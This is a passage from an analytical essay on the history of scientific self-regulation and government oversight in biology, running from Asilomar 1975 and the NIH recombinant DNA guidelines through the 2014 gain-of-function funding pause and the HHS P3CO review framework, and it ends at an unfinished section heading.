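Some participants did not know about a patent application that might have changed the discussion. A few weeks before the conference, Berg discovered that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied to patent the technique Cohen and Boyer had developed. Cobb describes him as horrified. If the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) adds that Berg kept quiet and let everyone else meet "in the dark" about the money at stake.

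Berg did not help invent the patented process, and nothing suggests that he wrote the terms to suit it. But participants voted on how soon the research could resume without knowing that two of the universities represented there hoped to make money from it. Boyer co-founded Genentech the year after the conference. Berg later argued that the Asilomar method would fail on questions where people had money at stake. Some people at Asilomar already had money at stake, and the conference worked partly because the others did not know.

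The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Cobb says the recent Biological Weapons Convention had apparently dealt with them. Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again* quotes an email from Susan Wright, another historian of the period, who describes the conference as a political event meant to support a decision already made to have NIH develop voluntary controls. She says the organizers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because those raised the most fundamental questions.

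The Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. According to Fredrickson, a spokesman for the delegation said after the final vote that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

The omission of a session on weapons matters because the moratorium relied on scientists who talked freely and published their results, so it could not constrain a government working in secret. Such a session would probably not have exposed the Soviet programme, and no vote in California could have stopped it. Dworkin, who presumably knew nothing about the programme, thought governments were the most likely abusers of science and that a meeting of experts could do little to control them.

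### Cambridge, 1976

Criticism from outside NIH's advisory committee made the rules stricter before NIH issued them. In mid-1975 the committee adopted a draft while some members who favored tighter rules were away. Many biologists thought the draft weaker than the Asilomar terms. Berg protested, 48 scientists at a Cold Spring Harbor meeting signed a joint letter, and newspapers took up the story. NIH had a more cautious subcommittee redraft the rules, and in December the full committee tightened the text with journalists watching (Peterson). Most of the critics were scientists too, but the episode is some evidence against trusting a small expert committee to get the rules right on its own.

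Ordinary citizens first had real influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, liked annoying Harvard, and he suggested to reporters that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its Guidelines, the city council held a hearing on whether to ban all recombinant DNA research in the city, including at MIT. Maxine Singer explained the science for NIH. The hearing lasted until one in the morning, and Distillations says the explanations confused officials.

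Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt and a citizens' review board, whose members included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT and heard more than a hundred hours of testimony. They also had Baltimore debate George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist at Harvard who opposed the research. After about six months they recommended that the city adopt the NIH Guidelines as law, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The council did so and, according to Peterson, added containment requirements and health monitoring.

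Scientists had feared that laypeople would panic, but these laypeople studied the subject and let the work go ahead. Public participation hardly changed the answer, though critics had hoped it would. It did change the legal force of the rules, because a city ordinance applied to research in Cambridge whoever paid for it.

In a talk that the U.S. House of Representatives reprinted, Singer said the board's report should settle doubts about whether the public could deal intelligently with complex technical questions. But when Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, ordered it to add non-scientists to its advisory committee, Berg and several others protested that laymen would not understand the issues (National Library of Medicine). NIH went ahead, and the rules continued to loosen after non-scientists took about a third of the seats.

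The Cambridge debate had drawbacks. Other cities and states took up the subject, and researchers began to worry about a patchwork of rules. Thomas Maniatis moved his experiments from Harvard to a more secure laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor. Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which Governor Hugh Carey vetoed in the summer of 1977 after what Xconomy calls "furious lobbying" by biologists, including Norton Zinder, who had signed the Berg letter.

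### The federal bills of 1977

Kennedy wanted to take the decision away from NIH. His bill would have created a national commission of eleven members, most of them nonscientists, to license laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account, describes teams of inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed requiring everyone to follow the NIH Guidelines, with fines of up to $50,000 and possible imprisonment.

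The Carter administration had a milder plan, which *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* described to universities. It would have required researchers to register projects, whether publicly or privately funded, before starting them. Covering privately funded projects would have closed the biggest gap in the Guidelines. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills, and none became law.

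The researchers lobbied hard against them. Berg travelled to city councils, university boards and public forums to head off what he called "pre-emptive strikes". He told Congress that governing the content and methods of research would stifle the creativity that had produced recombinant DNA and discourage young scientists from entering the field. When a California legislator implied that Berg supported a state bill to make strict rules permanent, Berg replied that he was "unalterably opposed" to its intent. He told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In February 1978 he drafted a new version of his 1974 letter, reporting that more than 250 studies had given no sign of harm to people or the environment. He never published it because by then he had little need to (Distillations).

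Lobbying was only one reason the bills failed. Peterson also mentions disagreements within Congress. Victor McElheny, who had covered Asilomar for the *New York Times*, recalled in Xconomy that Kennedy put off action in September 1977 and that the legislation died in a House committee. One cause was personal animosity between the committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee working on the bill. Meanwhile, scientists were holding workshops on the hazards, and their findings were reassuring.

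The United States came fairly close to creating a licensing commission for biology after Asilomar. Newspapers ran alarming headlines after the conference, and Kennedy held his first hearings two months later (Time's *Doomsday*). The commission was never created, partly because of two congressmen who disliked each other. Asilomar's admirers often credit the conference with keeping Congress from regulating the research, and it may have helped by giving legislators a set of working rules to point to.

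NIH then relaxed its rules quickly. It published the first major revision in January 1979, and a year later it moved almost all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By then it was funding more than a thousand recombinant DNA projects.

### Private money and a broken rule

Singer herself told Congress that the Guidelines had limits. She thought the threat of losing a grant was a powerful sanction, and researchers had even destroyed material they had made under the Asilomar terms because the stricter Guidelines prohibited it. But she saw an "urgent need" for enforceable rules on work that the government did not fund. NIH had no authority to make such rules, and she added that it was the wrong agency to do so because it was a principal sponsor of the research (U.S. House of Representatives).

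Grace found that companies mostly followed the Guidelines, though no law required them to. They may have had a commercial reason as well as a concern for their reputations. According to Peterson, Califano had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the Guidelines during development. A drug company that ignored the Guidelines might therefore have been unable to sell its products. It is hard to say how much this mattered in the early years, when no company had a product ready, but it gave the government influence over privately funded work without a new law.

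The best-known breach happened where the Guidelines did apply. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the rat insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the copies and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but the public learned of the breach only that September, when the journal *Science* reported it. The next year, Dworkin cited the team's published result as one of the first benefits of the new technology.

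Nobody was harmed, and NIH approved the carrier later in 1977, so the breach was a small matter for safety. It is more worrying as a test of enforcement, because the rule broke down during a race for an important and valuable result, when rules are under the most strain. NIH lacked the staff to watch laboratories and relied on each university's own committee. A journalist told the public what had happened.

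### What defenders say

Singer answered the complaint about the narrow agenda by arguing that scientists must not knowingly harm people in their research, so they had treated recombinant DNA as a question of safety. She said people should also discuss the ethics of later applications, but in other settings and with many more participants. She also thought nobody could take responsibility for applying knowledge that did not yet exist (U.S. House of Representatives).

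The practical half of this argument is convincing. Berg's group had four days, and the participants could barely agree on how to classify experiments with animal DNA. If they had also had to settle questions about germ warfare and human heredity, they would very likely have agreed on nothing, and the moratorium might have collapsed. The other half is weaker, because if people may discuss applications only after researchers have the knowledge, most of the options will always be gone by then, as Dworkin complained. Nor did anyone organize the wider discussion Singer had in mind with anything like the same scale or urgency.

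Defenders also argue that a statute would have been slower to loosen. Peterson says the leading researchers feared that Congress or a regulatory agency would respond to public alarm with sweeping restrictions that would be hard to change. Given the later evidence, a rigid law would have delayed useful research without improving safety.

But NIH was not especially quick to change its rules either. Its first Guidelines contained no procedure for amending them, as Singer explained to Yanow in *Recombinant DNA Research and NIH*, so NIH had to revise everything at once, which took two and a half years. The 1979 version included a way to amend parts of it, which is probably why the next changes came faster. Congress could have written a similar procedure into a law, or left the details to Kennedy's commission. The choice in 1977 between guidelines and a statute was more about who would have the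 power to revise the rules than about how flexible the rules would be.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from history that scientists can regulate themselves effectively. Its example is the first version of the NIH Guidelines. Scientists did write sensible rules in that case, but a government agency issued them and enforced them with its grants, so the example is little evidence of what scientists can do without one.

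### Asilomar again, February 2025

For the fiftieth anniversary, about 300 people from 25 countries met at the same conference centre. The organizers designed the event partly to answer the old criticisms. They brought in social scientists, policymakers, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, along with 60 younger participants (Cernea Clark, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 2025). The five themes included biological weapons and the use of AI in biotechnology.

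The organizers gave up on a single statement because there were so many people and subjects. Participants instead wrote separate documents called "entreaties" and published the 27 that at least 30 attendees, about a tenth of those present, would endorse. Attendees broadly agreed on opposing biological weapons and the creation of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. They reached no consensus on AI, dangerous pathogens or the use of engineered bacteria on farms. Two entreaties on using biotechnology in conservation only set out the arguments on each side.

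Cobb, who took part, noticed that participants had again left out important subjects. They did not debate gene drives, which spread a modification through a wild population, or changes to human embryos. They said little about gain-of-function research, although the organizers had explicitly put it forward. This complicates the usual criticism of 1975, because a large and varied group can avoid a subject even when the organizers don't keep it off the agenda.

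Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against gain-of-function research, was furious. He pointed out that the group had agreed about mirror life, a danger perhaps ten years away, but not about enhanced viruses that laboratories already had in their freezers. He also quotes Richard Roberts, a Nobel Prize winner who attended the original meeting in 1975 and thought it was very good. Roberts was "a bit disappointed" by the new one, mainly because he could not see a clear agenda.

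Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) offers a more useful criticism. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own behaviour, which NIH could turn into rules. The entreaty they signed in 2025 asked other people to act and committed the signatories to nothing, so it gave regulators nothing to turn into policy. On this account, the public was still mainly an audience in 2025.

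The wider guest list explains some of the difference. Most of the scientists at the first Asilomar did the experiments being debated or worked close to them, so they could agree to stop. Many participants at the second had no such experiments to give up. They had a better claim to speak for people who might bear the risks, but they could not make commitments on behalf of the laboratories that create those risks.

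## The case for a government pause: gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop some of their own experiments, much as Berg and his colleagues had in 1974. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which virologists often use to study influenza. The results caused a public dispute and, as Akst recalled in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, a year-long halt. The halt was voluntary and covered only certain work with H5N1. Both groups had finished the experiments that worried people most before it began, so the first argument was about whether to publish the results.

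### The bird-flu papers and the first halt

NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, at first recommended publishing the two papers with some details removed. In early 2012 officials summoned its members to Bethesda, Maryland, and handed them new drafts. A foreign government considered one of the drafts too dangerous to send by post or email. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, the members now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

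Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose part of NIH had funded the work, argued for publication. The board voted to publish both papers. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument convincing but remembered sitting in an empty part of the airport afterwards, wondering what would happen if something went wrong. The board may well have been right, but it had heard the case for publication from the officials who funded the research.

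Federal officials wrote several new rules around the time of the halt. Under a March 2012 policy, agencies had to check research on fifteen pathogens and toxins for projects that people might misuse. In February 2013, a month after the halt ended, HHS began sending certain proposals to an internal panel before funding them. The panel considered only projects that might enable H5N1, and later another bird flu called H7N9, to spread through the air among mammals. It met in private, and NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) reports that it had reviewed only a handful of projects by October 2014.

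Kawaoka thought these rules should have been enough. "I do not know what else is needed," he told NPR (2014), adding that researchers would never satisfy critics who wanted zero risk. But some critics doubted that the experiments were worth doing under any rules. Marc Lipsitch, the Harvard epidemiologist, had noticed that a drug-resistant flu that spread around the world a few years earlier carried a mutation that had crippled the virus in laboratory tests. The common strain had kept evolving in the wild until the same mutation became an advantage. Lipsitch concluded that a laboratory result about one strain might be misleading about another, or be out of date by the time anyone published it.

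The researchers' halt therefore ended with new rules for a few experiments but no agreement on whether the experiments were worth the risk. Nobody had yet seriously tried to measure the risk or the benefit.

### Accidents and rival statements

In 2014 Lipsitch and a co-author argued that each of these projects carried a small chance of starting a pandemic. They based this on records of how often laboratory workers caught the pathogens they studied, and they also described safer ways to get similar information. Some prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the infection data and exaggerated the danger. Kawaoka said his research had already shown that countries should keep stocks of bird-flu vaccine, and he did not think the safer methods were good enough (Undark).

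A run of accidents that summer gave the critics a much larger audience. In June, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July, six vials of smallpox virus were found in an unsecured storage room at NIH. Then news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. NSABB later pointed out that none of these accidents involved gain-of-function research. They mattered because people had assumed that the country's best laboratories could contain whatever they worked with.

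In July Lipsitch helped organize a meeting of about twenty people, mostly academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some members of this Cambridge Working Group wanted to ask the government for a moratorium. Others thought that would be too hostile to experiments and preferred to ask for a rigorous comparison of risks and benefits. The group's two-paragraph statement emphasized the comparison, and hundreds of scientists signed it. The group was also lucky in its timing, because the government had just dismissed NSABB's longest-serving members by email, and reporters telephoned during the meeting to find out what was going on.

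Many virologists resented the suggestion that their work was unsafe. Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University announced on a podcast that he would set up a rival website, Scientists for Science, to dispute the need for a risk-benefit assessment. "You cannot tell scientists what to work on," he said, because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. The site's statement expressed confidence in existing safety standards and called for open debate. Undark reports that it attracted hundreds of signatures.

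In 1974 the field's most respected scientists asked for a halt, and their colleagues complied. In 2014 scientists were openly divided, and many of those who opposed a halt were doing the research or similar work. Another voluntary moratorium would have needed the agreement of people who had just signed a statement saying existing standards were adequate.

### What the government stopped

NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gave the accidents as the reason for the pause. The U.S. Government notice of 17 October 2014 withheld new federal money from any project that researchers could reasonably expect to give an influenza, SARS or MERS virus "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route", and asked for a voluntary halt to other such work. Officials chose these viruses because they can cause serious illness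 and spread easily through the air. They left open the possibility of adding others after consulting the agencies that funded the research.

The accompanying FAQ allowed researchers to continue testing natural viruses unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible. Researchers could also work with isolated genes or computer models. The government said flu surveillance should generally continue, but "influenza" meant any influenza virus, including seasonal strains.

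Two other features made the definition broad. An experiment needed only one of the two expected effects, because the definition joined them with "and/or". The effect also had to appear in mammals, but not necessarily in people. Scientists who want to test a treatment for MERS, for example, need a small laboratory animal that the virus makes ill. If they adapt the virus to sicken that animal, the virus becomes more harmful to a mammal, even if it becomes no more dangerous to humans. Kanta Subbarao, a biologist at Fauci's institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), said the pause had affected this kind of work, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014).

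Some researchers told GBH that NIH had sent them "cease-and-desist" letters. The government said the letters notified scientists of the pause and asked them to work out whether it applied to them. Many could not tell. Kawaoka had approval for more H5N1 transmission studies, which he expected to stop, but he needed guidance on his other projects.

The official counts of affected projects differ slightly. An NIH official told NSABB (2014) that the pause would probably affect about 18, though the number was still changing. In December 2017 Collins said NIH had paused 21 projects and exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The Congressional Research Service gives 18 paused and 7 exempted. Both counts leave 11 projects without an exemption. They may differ because NIAID read the definition broadly and at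 first stopped more projects than eventually fell under the pause.

An internal NIAID group looked at the strains and experiments in each project. When considering an exemption, the institute asked what the research was for, whether drugs or vaccines against the virus existed, whether a safer method would work, and what might happen if nobody did the research. Only the director of NIH could grant an exemption. By late December 2014, NIH had already let some MERS and flu studies resume (Root (2014), *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies*).

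### Measuring the risk

The White House had allowed six months for expert advice and three more for writing a policy. NSABB took nineteen months to finish its advice, and HHS took nearly nineteen more to adopt a policy.

The National Academies held the first public workshop in December 2014. The microbiologist David Relman, a speaker, asked for more precision about which work should cause the most concern (National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015)). Many others thought the term "gain of function" was too broad. NSABB had already sent the government a statement about problems with how agencies were applying the pause. In May 2015 the board unanimously approved instructions for a formal assessment of risks and benefits (NSABB (2015)).

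NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, $1.1 million to do the assessment. The firm's 1,001-page report came out in December 2015 and covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia.

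Gryphon studied accidents as a chain of events. A person makes a mistake or a machine fails, the virus escapes containment, someone becomes infected, and that person infects others until the outbreak is beyond local control. Only a small fraction of accidents get past each step. Gryphon then compared an accident involving an enhanced virus with the same accident involving an unaltered one to see how much risk the enhancement added.

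Only some enhancements raised the risk by a factor of five to ten or more, mainly those that made a virus more transmissible, made it cause worse disease or helped it evade immunity. Differences of about a factor of two were too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the data. Gryphon thought deliberate misuse was most likely to come from someone who worked in the laboratory, or from an outsider with such a person's help. It considered the danger from publishing future studies small, largely because most of the information that would interest an attacker was already public. Some of that information was presumably public because of NSABB's 2012 vote.

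The clearest benefits came from fairly routine research. Vaccine makers need seasonal flu strains that grow well, and scientists need coronaviruses that make laboratory animals ill to study the disease and test treatments. Gryphon found no equally good substitute for either kind of work. It thought some studies of enhanced bird flu might help with surveillance, but mostly after progress in other areas, and experts disagreed sharply about this. The assessment therefore partly supported both the critics of the original bird-flu experiments and the scientists who complained that the pause had stopped useful work on MERS.

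The assessment could not establish how likely an accident was. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained that NIH had asked their firm for an absolute measure of risk, but they could provide only a relative one. The difference matters because the seriousness of an increase depends on the starting risk. Nobody knew the real probabilities, but suppose an accident had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a pandemic. An enhancement that made this ten times as likely would raise the chance to only one in a hundred million. If the chance were one in a thousand to begin with, even doubling it would be alarming.

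Most of the missing data concerned human error, which Gryphon identified as the main source of risk. In its model, a person was roughly thirty times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail and set it off. But the firm found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, and the study it cites is about bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota. It had to borrow most of its figures from the aerospace and nuclear industries. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents, and apparently nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

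The results also depended on which unaltered virus Gryphon used for comparison. For pandemic influenza it chose the 1918 strain, which is already so dangerous that hardly any change could make it much worse. Experiments on pandemic flu therefore seemed to add little risk, but might have seemed much riskier if compared with a milder strain. NSABB praised the assessment overall but pointed out this problem. It also noted that Gryphon had not estimated how likely any of the benefits were, so risks and benefits could not be compared directly. The assessment was useful for identifying which experiments deserved attention, but officials could not use it to decide whether those experiments were worth doing.

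### What NSABB recommended

NSABB discussed a draft of its advice at a second National Academies meeting in March 2016, and on 24 May voted unanimously to adopt a revised version with minor edits (CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*). The board wanted the government to focus on a small category it called gain-of-function research of concern. Its definition was broader than the pause's in that it was not limited to three viruses, but much narrower in other respects.

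| | The 2014 pause | NSABB's 2016 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any pathogen |
| Expected result | A virus more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air | A pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people |
| Treatment | No new money without an exemption | Review by a department-level panel before funding |
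| Privately funded work | A request to stop | The government should look for ways to oversee it |

An experiment on a natural virus that already had one of the two properties would count if it might add the other. Surveillance, studies of viruses already circulating and vaccine development generally would not count. This definition would probably have excluded most of the work whose suspension had angered virologists.

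For the rest, NSABB proposed eight principles, and a project had to satisfy all of them. Among the requirements, other scientists had to consider the question important, the expected pathogen had to be one that could arise in nature, and the laboratory had to show that it could work safely and respond to an accident. The project also had to have no safer alternative that would answer the question equally well. Lipsitch later saw a loophole in this last test, because a scientist could pass it easily by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment can answer, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become extremely contagious.

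Another principle required the potential benefits to justify the potential risks. HHS used similar wording in 2017. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called it "insufficient to protect the public" because it did not explicitly require the benefits to exceed the risks (Scientific American). But a stricter rule would have been hard to apply because there was no absolute measure of risk and no estimate of how likely the benefits were.

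NSABB accepted that some research should not go ahead at all, but it declined to draw up a list. It gave one example, combining traits of unrelated microbes in a way that almost never happens in nature. It also wanted an outside advisory body to examine the policy in public, and asked the government to consider collecting data on laboratory accidents.

### The case for the pause

A virologist who enhances a dangerous virus may gain a grant, a publication and perhaps an important discovery. The people who might catch the virus live all over the world, and nearly all of them have never heard of the experiment. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to virologists, however honest they are. Dworkin made a similar complaint about Asilomar, but the argument is stronger here because the viruses were already known to be dangerous.

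Lipsitch and Ebright based their case mainly on the likelihood of accidents. They thought a pathogen would most probably escape a laboratory through a worker who became infected without knowing it and went home. "A human is better at spreading viruses than an aerosol," Lipsitch said. Ebright argued that American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens regularly had serious safety lapses. Gryphon's finding that human error dominates the risk supports them on this point, although it does not show how often such errors would start an outbreak.

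They also thought the experiments had achieved little. Lipsitch said in 2017 that enhanced viruses had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic", and he wanted the government to stop privately funded experiments as well. If he was right about the benefits, they did not justify even a very small chance of a pandemic.

A pause also makes sense for people who are less sure about the benefits. If officials stop a project unnecessarily, scientists can usually restart it later, but nobody can call back a virus that has spread around the world. The Berg letter made much the same argument. In 2014, the government could also withhold money from scientists who disagreed.

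The pause, however, separated the judges from the beneficiaries less than this case requires. The White House ordered it, but NIH ran most of what followed. An NIH office administered NSABB and managed the whole deliberation, and its staff met weekly with Gryphon's. NIAID decided which of its own grants the pause covered, and the NIH director decided which to exempt. Kawaoka and Fouchier could not judge their own proposals, but the agency that had funded their field still made many of the decisions.

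### The case against it

The virologists complained mainly that the pause stopped far more than the experiments that had frightened people. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to suspend all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, although he said he had not proposed to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois waited a few months for a grant to study a strain he considered low-risk. Kawaoka warned that repeated interruptions would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs.

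They also argued that nature is a greater threat than any laboratory. Samuel Stanley, who chaired NSABB, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and said scientists had to stay a step ahead of it. This is a serious argument for studying how viruses evolve, but a weaker one for making the most dangerous viruses, since Lipsitch disputed that the results would predict what happens next in nature.

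Some of the harm to research may have been indirect. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher then at the University of Pittsburgh, told Undark that in 2017 university safety officers brought police to her lab to confiscate a shipment of weakened bird-flu viruses. The FBI called soon afterwards, and she hired a lawyer. The university said it had followed proper procedures. The dispute was about a different set of rules, but Lakdawala blamed the atmosphere after the events of 2014. She said scientists in her field now avoided experiments that might be critical to public health. Anice Lowen of Emory University thought unpredictable changes were hardest on students, who might spend two or three years on a project before finding they could not finish or publish it.

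These accounts show convincingly that the pause was clumsy. They are less informative about the harm to public health, because the vaccines or warnings that a few months of delay may have prevented are hard to count. Much of the complaint was also about the definition, which officials could have made narrower, but NSABB took more than a year and a half to produce a narrower one. If the government had waited for it, the riskiest projects could have continued to receive new funding.

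### Where matters stood in December 2017

NIH ended the pause when HHS adopted its new review system, P3CO, which drew on NSABB's advice. Lipsitch called this "a small step forward" because there was now a formal process for deciding what to fund, though he thought a proper review would reject the experiments altogether. Collins did not consider it "a particularly significant change". He said NIH had been assessing projects and granting exemptions throughout the pause, and the new policy made the process regular.

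Several of the hardest questions were still open. Officials had not agreed on how much risk was acceptable, and they lacked the data to measure that risk. Ritterson and Casagrande noted that the White House's guidance did not take up the proposal for a national record of laboratory accidents. They suggested spending $5 million a year on safety research and tracking, about a tenth of one percent of NIAID's budget. Privately funded scientists had no general duty to submit their plans for review. The new framework also did not explain how scientists should report sensitive findings in journals, the problem NSABB had met in Bethesda to discuss in 2012 (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

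Fouchier was pleased that there was finally progress. He hoped to resubmit his proposals for gain-of-function studies of bird flu, which had won approval before the pause.

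## Review after the pause: from P3CO to the 2026 funding ban

Under P3CO, a panel at HHS had to review any plan to enhance a dangerous virus before NIH could fund it. The panel reviewed four plans in about seven years. NIH, the potential funder, decided which plans the panel saw.

### How P3CO worked

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) used the test NSABB had proposed. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be highly virulent and so transmissible that it could spread uncontrollably among people. Such a pathogen was "enhanced" if it resulted from somebody increasing a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or both. A virus found in nature never counted as enhanced, however dangerous it was. The framework also excluded surveillance and vaccine development.

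A proposal then went through five steps.

1. A scientist applied for a grant in the usual way, and other scientists judged whether the research was sound.
2. If the funding agency was interested, its staff asked whether the project was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. If they thought it was, they had to refer it to the department.
3. HHS convened a review group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health. The group studied an analysis of the project's risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
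4. The group judged the project against eight criteria and made a recommendation.
5. The funding agency made the decision, wrote any extra precautions into the grant, and reported what it had done to HHS and the White House.

The criteria closely followed NSABB's eight principles, which included comparing risks with benefits and looking for a safer method. Researchers also had to communicate their results responsibly, the grant had to allow continuing oversight, and the research had to be ethically justifiable.

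One criterion required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic, which seems backwards at first. Presumably, scientists might learn something useful from a threat that could arise naturally, but had little reason to invent one that could not.

The group was supposed to recommend against any project that failed even one criterion. It could accept other projects as they stood, or on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments or took further precautions.

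None of these recommendations bound the funding agency. The National Security Council had decided that only the funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The White House guidance behind P3CO was not binding either. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), from the president's science office (OSTP), only encouraged agencies to give oversight to people who did not report to the head of the unit that wanted to fund the work. HHS followed this advice for the review group, but the funders still decided what to refer to it.

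### Four projects

HHS's *Research Reviews* lists everything the group reviewed while P3CO was active.

| Project | Referred | Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 bird flu might spread through the air | 2018 | Acceptable, with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; its support has since ended |
| How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | 2018 | Acceptable, with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; its support ended in August 2020 |
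| A network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded the rest of the project until March 2021 |
| Undisclosed | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

The two bird-flu projects had passed scientific review in 2013 before the 2014 pause interrupted them. In the meantime, NIAID let the researchers spend the money on other work. The review group concluded that no safer method would answer either project's question equally well. It asked for changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and NIAID made those changes conditions of the grants.

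Official accounts of the 2019 project disagree. HHS now says the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. GAO reported in 2023 that the group had found the project acceptable with added precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. The practical result was the same, but the difference affects how strict the group appears. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right because HHS does not publish proposals it declines to fund.

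Four projects is a small number, but it is hard to interpret. The 2014 pause had stopped about twenty projects, and HHS identifies only two of those as later going through P3CO. This is surely partly because the new definition was much narrower, as NSABB had intended. NIH may also not have been referring everything it should have. The record cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it contains only the projects that NIH did refer.

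### What the auditors found

In 2023, GAO concluded that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every relevant project, because the review group could consider only what a funding agency sent it, and HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help, while NIH officials said the criteria were already clear. Yet NIAID, the part of NIH that had made every referral up to then, had written its own guidance telling staff to refer a project when in doubt.

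GAO also complained that HHS would not say who sat on the review group or how it applied the eight criteria, so GAO could not tell whether the members had the right expertise. The chair said this was to protect the members, and officials reported that agency staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted that the concern was real, but thought HHS could describe the members' qualifications without naming them.

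GAO did not list a lack of independence among P3CO's failings. At NIAID, a programme officer picked out projects that might need review, and a committee within the institute decided whether to refer them. This was better than leaving the choice to one person, but everyone involved worked for the institute that was considering whether to fund the research. This was P3CO's most serious weakness, because the review group never saw projects that the institute wrongly failed to refer. By comparison, the group's lack of binding power did little visible harm. When GAO checked the two bird-flu grants, it found that NIAID had added the conditions the group recommended.

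One set of NIH grants shows how much depended on the referral. EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, received three NIH awards worth about $8 million and passed some of the money to other institutions, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH did not refer the research to the review group. Its officials told GAO that nobody had shown the bat coronaviruses in the study could infect people, so the viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans.

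But NIH did think there was some risk, and it told the researchers to stop work on certain altered viruses if they grew more than a specified amount. It was preparing for a result that it had officially decided not to anticipate. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that NIH handled this condition badly. NIH learned only from a late progress report that growth had reached the limit, and it did not follow up on the missing report until nearly two years after it was due. EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and that the growth was enhanced, and the auditors did not judge the science. None of this shows that the research had anything to do with the origin of Covid-19, which is still in dispute.

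NSABB (2023) also criticized the definition, warning that officials might overlook risky research if they reviewed only pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. The board itself had proposed that test seven years earlier. A virus that spreads extremely well but makes most people moderately ill might fail that test and still overwhelm hospitals.

GAO made two recommendations to HHS about P3CO, to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about the reviews. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with them, and GAO still listed both as open in March 2025.

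### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

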